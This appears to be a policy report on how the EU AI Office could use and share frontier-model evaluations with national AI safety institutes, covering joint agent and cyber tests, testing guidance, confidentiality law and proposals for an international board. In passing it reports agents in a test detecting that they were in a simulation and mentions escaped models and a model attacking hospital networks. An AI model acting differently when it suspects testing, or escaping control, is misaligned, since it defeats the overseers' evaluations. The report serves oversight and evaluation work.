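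Automated grading was less reliable for agents than it had been for conversations. Two AI graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually too lenient. One task was for an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders treated the request as harmless. Suppose a provider reports that an automated grader passed 80% of its agent's actions. If the grader is wrong in 23% of cases, always by being too lenient, people would pass only 57%.

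### The cybersecurity tests

The AI Office itself ran tests in the cybersecurity strand, alongside the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The three teams used two open models, E and F, and two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder, professional-level tasks).

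With the standard instructions and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of test therefore affected the score far more than the choice of model. The teams then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are | from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%, and Model F's was much less sensitive |
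| Attempts per task | up to 10 | the score became more certain up to about five attempts, then hardly any more |
| Token limit | from 2.5 million to 5 million | almost no additional successes |
| Tools | removing the Python tool or the command-line tools | slightly lower scores and far more tokens used |
| Instructions | adding guidance on how to reason | no significant effect |

At high temperatures, Model E tried many more different commands but solved fewer tasks. Model F may have been steadier only because its other sampling settings kept it from choosing very unlikely tokens. Testers who report the temperature but not those settings could easily, and wrongly, attribute the steadiness to the model itself.

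UK AISI's published summary and the key findings of Seah and colleagues both mistakenly name Model F as the model that got worse. The detailed results consistently show that it was Model E. The mistake does little harm in a research exercise with anonymous models, but a similar one in a decision to restrict a product could give the provider grounds for an appeal.

The number of attempts matters most when testers decide what counts as success. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. All 45 count as solved if one success in ten is enough, and none do if the model must succeed every time, so the choice of rule changes the score by 57 percentage points. The looser rule suits a test of cyber offence, while the stricter one suits a company that wants to rely on the model to protect its network.

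When the Python tool was removed, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. On Intercode, this raised Model E's token use 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold. Removing a tool to make a test safer may therefore only make the test slower and more expensive.

The finding on token limits is already out of date. Models E and F gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens, but Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million in UK AISI's tests in April 2026. A limit that was more than enough for one model can therefore lead testers to greatly underestimate what a later one can do.

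Faults in the test environment were also common. A search for typical error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". A better model might have found a way around many of the faults, but they still make a low score less reassuring.

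The Network as a whole does not appear to have published another joint test since then, but two members have continued on a smaller scale. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, using tools and environments closer to those of a real workplace. The added realism addresses a weakness of the 2025 exercise, in which some agents detected that they were in a simulation.

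### What the members agree on

On 13 February 2026 the Network published the points on which its members agreed, along with questions they had not settled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
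- check the quality of the test and its results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is standard scientific practice, but the exercises show that even skilled teams can easily fall short of it. The Network's own multilingual results, for example, came from a single run per language, apart from a few consistency checks.

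The members left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what evaluators with little money should do first, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of just models.

Some members have since proposed answers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on systems because people use models through them. The AI Office's safety unit has written a post for the same series. Canada's institute recommends including a confidence interval with almost every result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), points out that a model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83.

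In July 2026 the Network turned part of the consensus into detailed guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to grade all models the same way, but allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also advises them to keep full records of the models' answers and the graders' decisions, and to check automated grading against human judgements.

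The guidance suggests dividing a test into three parts to keep testers from tuning their prompts to the final questions. With 100 tasks, evaluators might use three for first experiments, 72 for improving the prompts and 25 for the final score. But a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of ten percentage points, which is too large for most decisions about a threshold. The guidance calls the proportions a rule of thumb, and larger tests can keep far more tasks for the final score.

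### What a regulator can use

The results of the joint exercises could hardly support a decision about a particular model. The published scores from the second and third exercises don't identify the models. The AI Office may know which models they are, but the tests would still be weak evidence. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight points either way, not counting mistakes in translation and grading.

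Of the four risks that the Code makes compulsory to assess, the exercises directly tested only cyber offence. The leak and fraud tests used agents with few added protections, so they are weak evidence of how a finished product with filters and monitoring would behave. If the Commission used them to justify restricting a current frontier model, they would probably fail suitability, the first step of the proportionality test that the Joint Research Centre (2026) describes.

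American and British officials came much closer to that kind of evidence in December 2024. According to NIST, their two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, with the company's consent, and gave OpenAI their findings while it could still act on them.

The joint tests' methods are more useful to the AI Office than their scores. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks, and that a score of 50 would trigger stronger safeguards. In the joint tests, 13% to 40% of failures involved a faulty environment. At that rate, about 8 to 23 of the model's 58 failures would be in doubt, and if it would have solved all of those tasks, its true score would be between 50 and 65. The model would probably have failed most of them anyway, but officials would have a good reason to demand the test records before accepting the score of 42.

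Running the cybersecurity tests also gave the Office's staff practice before they had the power to order an evaluation. They have seen how a setting or a wrong file name can change a result, and a provider's lawyers will look for such mistakes.

Agreed methods could also help the Commission in court. Guidance from ten members, including the United States, is good evidence of what the Act means by state-of-the-art testing. An American company would find it harder to dismiss a method that its own government helped develop. But the guidance is not binding, and it would help a provider just as much if the Office departed from it without good reason.

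The guidance currently gives the Office the least help with its most pressing needs. It covers automated tests of models' abilities but omits attacks on safeguards, tests of what models tend to do, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can help officials measure a model's hacking skill but not decide what level is too high. After meeting in Seoul in July, the members planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to AISI. This would help the Office more than another round of scores for anonymous models, because the Office's first cases are likely to concern agents that broke into other companies' systems.

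## How the AI Office and the institutes could share the testing

The joint exercises used models already available to every tester, so nobody had to hand over a company's secrets. Sharing a test of an unreleased commercial model is harder, because the records may contain trade secrets and findings that matter to national security. EU law lets the AI Office exchange such information with foreign regulators, but the British and American institutes, which have much of the testing experience, are not regulators.

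### What the AI Office may pass on

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to keep what they learn in that work confidential. Recital 167 lists the interests at stake, including trade secrets, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task.

An Oxford Law Blogs post (2025) objects that the Act does not define "strictly necessary", and that a company can often block or delay disclosure just by calling something confidential. This seems exaggerated for general-purpose models, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a formal request, and since the summer of 2026 it has had detailed rules on who may see confidential documents in a case. But the undefined standard could still cause trouble if the Office asks for more than it needs because it wants to share the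 material with someone else.

Paragraph 5 of the article, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees adequate protection.

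UK AISI and CAISI do not fit this wording well, since neither has powers over companies. One could argue that an arrangement with the UK would be with the government, which does regulate, and that UK AISI is simply the part of it that understands AI models. But almost any public body would then count as "regulatory", so a court might well prefer the narrow reading. A provider whose test records had been shared with UK AISI under the broad reading would have a good reason to sue.

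The Office has safer options. A provider can agree to the exchange, or send the same documents to Brussels and London itself. Its consent covers only its own secrets, not classified information or another company's data. Paragraph 4 also preserves existing rights to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. If a model were attacking hospital networks, the Office could probably warn the British without forwarding the provider's incident report.

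Paragraph 5 does not restrict sharing between the Office and the French institute, INESIA, because France is not a third country, though the general duty of confidentiality still applies. EU law also does not stop a British institute from sending its own findings to the Office. The institute's agreement with the developer is more likely to prevent that.

### Could an institute be the Commission's expert?

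If the Commission appointed UK AISI as an independent expert, the institute would get access through the Commission's decision, and its staff would work under the Act's confidentiality rules. That would probably avoid the argument about who counts as a regulator.

The institute would still have to pass the independence check, in which the Commission considers an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out a "shared intent" and doesn't look like a contract, but it shows that the institute's parent ministry wants the company's help with the government's plans for AI in the economy. Google's competitors could therefore complain that the institute might favour Google, and critics could say the same if it tested one of Google's own models. The institute's detailed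 access agreements may count as contracts, but their terms are mostly unpublished.

None of this automatically excludes the institute. It would be odd to exclude a tester because companies had let it test their models, since that testing is how it gained its expertise.

Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires experts to keep sensitive information confidential and to follow the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, but UK AISI exists largely to inform the British government. If its staff discovered, while working for the Commission, that a model could disable a power grid, British ministers would expect to hear at once, but the staff would need the Commission's permission to tell them. The Commission and UK AISI would have to agree before the test on who may receive an urgent warning.

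### Foreign tests have no special status

Under Article 39 of the Act, a body in a third country can assess whether a high-risk AI system meets the rules if the EU has an agreement with that country. Chapter V has no equivalent for general-purpose models. A provider can't meet its testing duty just by showing that an institute in London or Washington has examined its model. The AI Office may use the institute's result as evidence, but does not have to accept it.

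Mutual recognition would be difficult to negotiate even if both sides wanted it, because the institutes don't issue anything like a certificate. UK AISI reports what a model managed to do in a test but doesn't declare the model safe enough to sell, so the EU would have no British verdict to recognise.

No agreement between the AI Office and UK AISI on sharing tests appears to be public, but the institutes have agreements with each other. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes one with Britain from May, under which the two countries aim to share information about new capabilities and good testing practice. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time,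 so the partners in such an agreement evidently don't need equal experience.

The EU has at least said it intends to do something similar. In her September 2026 State of the Union address, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

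### Following one result to Brussels

Suppose the Californian company gives UK AISI a new model in March. The institute runs 100 hacking tasks, with the same mix of easy, medium and hard as in the earlier example, and allows five attempts at each. The model solves 45, which is below the company's threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards, so the company releases it in May and cites the result in its Model Report. In June the AI Office wants to rely on the score instead of running its own test.

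The Office should start by asking which version the institute tested. In April the company trained the model further, which raised its chance of success per attempt from 20% to 25% on the medium tasks and from 2% to 4% on the hard ones. Over five attempts, these small gains raise the expected total from 45 to about 52, which is above the threshold. The Commission treats both versions as legally the same model, so the company could truthfully write that the institute had tested "the model" even if it had tested only the earlier version.

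To check that the released model is the one it tested, the institute can record a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the weights file. Changing any number in the file changes the hash. The company then provides the hash of the version it released. If the two hashes differ, the institute or the Office can repeat part of the test. They should also record the filters and tools, because those can change a result even if the weights stay the same.

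The Office then asks to see the test. The institute keeps its tasks secret so that no developer can train a model on them. The company knows little more than the score, so it can't supply the five random samples of inputs and outputs that the Code requires in a Model Report. The institute could send some directly to the Office, but under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the European Commission documents for a fining case accepts that the accused provider may get access to them. The provider's outside lawyers and experts could normally read them unredacted.

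The regulation has exceptions to the provider's right of access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if the harm from disclosure would outweigh its value to the defence. The right also excludes confidential papers of "other competent authorities", though it is unclear whether a foreign research institute is one. Even if this exclusion applies, the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove a breach. An institute could limit the harm from disclosure by sending a few tasks it no longer uses, with an explanation of how they compare with the current ones.

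Relying on the company's consent can also fail, because the company can withhold bad results. Suppose its agreement allows the institute to advise British ministers but requires the company's permission for any other use of the records. The company will gladly agree to share a score of 45 but might refuse to share a 55. If three of ten tested models exceeded their thresholds, the Office might receive all seven results below the thresholds and only one of the three above. It would then see a problem in one out of eight models, when the true rate was three out of ten.

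The company should therefore have to decide before the test, when nobody knows the result. Without an agreement, the Office can still demand whatever report the company holds and fine the company if it refuses, but it can't order a British institute to hand over the rest.

Sharing is hardest when a finding is classified. The institute may also discover that the model gives unexpectedly good help with nuclear material, and the British government may classify that part of the result. The Model Report would then mention the test but not the classified finding. Even if the British government shared the finding with security-cleared officials in Brussels, they couldn't easily use it to fine the company, because the company has a right to see the documents supporting the accusation, at least in redacted form.

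The finding would still be useful as a confidential tip. The Office could use it to decide which risk to examine first, then run its own test and rely on that result.

The AI Office should insist on matching model versions and full records mainly when a foreign result favours the provider, because a wrongly reassuring result may lead it not to look any further. The Office will repeat the test before acting on a worrying result, so a false alarm does little harm.

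### Four ways to work together

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for cooperation between the AI Office and UK AISI, with four levels. In collaboration, both bodies work on a problem together. In coordination, each adapts its work to the other's so that their results are compatible and they avoid needless repetition. In communication, they share information without expecting each other to change anything. In separation, they work independently, which the paper recommends for sensitive tests or where the two bodies have different priorities.

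They wrote in March 2025, when the AI Office had not yet tested a model and was still looking for its lead scientific adviser. The Office has since gained staff, practice and legal powers, so it could now contribute more to a partnership. The four most obvious ways to share the work would use different levels:

| Option | Level | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common methods | coordination | results that both sides can compare | every tester makes the same mistake |
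| Division by risk area | coordination | fewer repeated tests | nobody covers a risk if one tester loses access |
| Shared staff | collaboration | skills spread quickly | people take secrets with them |
| Pooled results | communication, or collaboration if each side recognises the other's results | each side learns from tests it did not run | false reassurance |

Common methods are the easiest option because they require almost no confidential information, and the International Network already works on them. But if all testers use the same tools, repeating a test becomes a weaker check. If two institutes each have a 20% chance of missing a danger and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. That rises to 20% if all the misses come from faulty software they share. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest that the two bodies interpret results separately where the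 methods are uncertain. A sensible compromise would be for testers to agree on what each must report, such as the number of attempts, but build their own tasks.

Dividing the testing by risk area would save much more work. If three government testers each examined the Code's four compulsory risks in 30 new models a year, they would run 360 evaluations. Assigning one lead tester and one checker to each risk would reduce that to 240, and using only a lead tester would reduce it to 120.

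The last arrangement is tempting, but it fails if the only tester doesn't get access to a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. If the EU had left all hacking tests to UK AISI, it would have had no result to use. With the extra 120 evaluations, a second tester can take over and may notice the first one's mistakes.

Thurnherr and colleagues also propose dividing the work by type. UK AISI could lead on new test methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office concentrates on standardising tests, fitting them into regulation and supporting outside evaluators. They expect UK AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to be especially useful to the Office and to providers. This division suits both bodies' strengths, though the Office would still need enough technical skill to recognise a bad test.

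Under either kind of division, the two governments could accept different levels of risk, so they could use the same score and still disagree about whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The Commission has to make that judgement itself when it issues an order or a fine, even if another body tested the model.

Five researchers on loan from UK AISI would enlarge the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit by about 14%, but would take at most 5% of UK AISI's technical staff. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies jointly fund researchers who rotate between them. Britain's recent agreement with Australia lays the groundwork for similar staff exchanges, according to Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks*.

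A researcher on loan could work on methods and practice environments without seeing any company's documents. Work on a live investigation would be more valuable but much riskier, because the researcher would later return to a government that isn't supposed to receive the information. The Office could start loaned researchers on methods and reserve live cases for people it appoints as experts.

Pooling results is the most ambitious option. Nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, took a small step towards it in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains a promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The signatories also want the International Network to help make results comparable and accessible to more countries. Anthropic,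 Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed the declaration.

Such a repository would help most with ordinary capabilities and the details of how each tester got its score, and least with biological weapons, where the most important results are too sensitive to publish. The companies also promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, which leaves a company free to keep giving evaluators as little time as it does now.

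The declaration's signatories also see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely warnings. Thurnherr and colleagues had recommended a guide to how the bodies' definitions differ, because one side might count an escaped model as a serious incident while the other records a near miss. The Office could write such a guide without revealing anything confidential.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

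The best argument for sharing is that very few people can test a frontier model well, and they can't staff every institute. Sharing would also save companies time. If three governments each wanted 20 business days with a model and took turns, testing would last 12 weeks. A company that could satisfy all three with one set of tests might finish in four weeks. American officials want to test new models first, which makes it more likely that governments will test one after another. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to want governments to accept each other's work.

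But sharing findings might destroy the trust that makes voluntary testing possible. A company now gives its model to UK AISI because it gets useful criticism at little legal risk. If the findings went to the AI Office, the Commission could use them to help justify a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would be an expected cost of €6 million. Its lawyers might advise it to offer the institute less time, a more heavily filtered version of the model or nothing. The British public would then lose some or all of the benefit of a safety test because of an EU law that does not protect it.

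This fear is reasonable, but sharing seems to add less risk than it first appears. A company breaches the Act by failing to deal adequately with a danger, not by finding one before release. The Office may learn of a bad result anyway from a signatory's Model Report. If a company stopped working with UK AISI, the Commission would still have the power to test its models.

There is little evidence on how companies would react. No public case appears to show a company refusing an institute's test for fear of an EU fine. UK AISI lost early access in September 2026, apparently because American officials wanted to go first. This loss weakens the case for protecting the present arrangement above all else, since UK AISI can lose access even when it shares nothing with the EU. But it also shows how little it takes for a company to exclude a foreign institute.

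The Commission could reduce the risk by explaining in advance how it will use shared findings. It could say, for instance, that it will not base a fine on a voluntary test if the company told the Office about the problem and fixed it before release. A company that hid the result would not get this protection. The Commission would give up little under this policy, because a danger that the company has already removed would rarely justify a large fine.

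### Depending on other governments

The EU also has to consider what happens if a partner government changes its mind. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed in answers to members of parliament that a purely American decision in June abruptly cut off Dutch and other European users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

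An agreement with UK AISI would not remove this dependence, because UK AISI also relies on American companies. If the US government asks those companies to withhold a model from UK AISI, a European regulator waiting for the institute's results will not get them. A partner's interests may also affect which tests it runs. CAISI works mainly on national security, so it has little reason to spend weeks testing whether a model manipulates voters in Slovakia.

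These are good reasons for the EU to keep its own ability to test, but not to refuse help. The Office has too few people to examine every risk in every model, and a warning from abroad about one model could save it months of searching. It can use such warnings safely if it can check the important ones itself. To do that, it needs at least a small team able to run the most demanding tests for each compulsory risk, with secure computers and access to the models arranged in advance. The French institute and the Joint Research Centre could provide part of this without any agreement with a third country.

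### Proposals for an international body

Governments went beyond technical cooperation in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of von der Leyen when it appeared on 21 September. They called for:

- companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, in which qualified evaluators get enough access to assess the risks;
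- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation;
- UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not. Although five of the International Network's ten members were on the original list, these absences matter particularly for testing because the US and UK institutes test the most advanced models before release.

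The leaders' demand for mandatory testing is ambiguous because they addressed it to companies, which can make tests mandatory in their own protocols without any law requiring them. If the leaders meant a legal duty, they went further than the AI Act, which leaves the use of independent evaluators to the Code. By signing, von der Leyen endorsed a standard that EU law does not yet include.

Canada has the most specific idea for a new institution. In mid-September Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested a "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that AI minister Evan Solomon discussed a Technology Stability Board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon said it would evaluate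 models before release.

The comparison with finance fits only partly. The Financial Stability Board coordinates its members' rules, makes recommendations and identifies banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system, while national authorities do the detailed supervision. A board that tested AI models itself would need laboratories, secure computers and scarce specialists, and it would compete for them with the institutes it was supposed to help. A board closer to the financial one could leave the testing to the institutes, compare their results and name the models that need the strictest supervision. The AI Office and other regulators would then decide what to do under their own laws.

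The EU would also need a legal basis for sending such a board confidential information. Article 78(5) allows exchanges with the regulatory authorities of third countries, but an international secretariat isn't a third-country authority. Providers could consent to the sharing, or the founding treaty could include its own confidentiality rules, but a loose political agreement would probably not be enough.

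The board has some support outside government. Uuk reports that November's open letter also asked EU leaders to back it. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, the heads of the largest American developers, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, instead favoured independent testing and a US-led body in plans they published by July, but disagreed about Washington's role. An American-led body might get better access to American models, but the EU would have little reason to rely on it unless European officials could see the records and repeat the tests.

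The US government has rejected international control of AI. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposes any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence" (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the Paris talks in November. But the United States didn't sign the resulting declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

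EU leaders hope that the midterm elections have improved their chances of a global agreement. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels is renewing its push now that Trump is weaker at home. Von der Leyen sees an opening in the new Congress but expects progress to take time. Canada's AI minister, Solomon, sounds less patient. On 3 December he said that countries needed to set up a safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In September he had avoided saying that Canada would lead the effort.

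A board without the United States could still agree on methods, collect incident reports and compare tests of models already on sale in its members' countries. It could do much less about unreleased American models, because its members would depend on the companies' cooperation, and the US government might tell the companies to refuse. The EU has more leverage than most members over any company that wants to sell in its market, but that leverage is weakest for a model the company keeps to itself.
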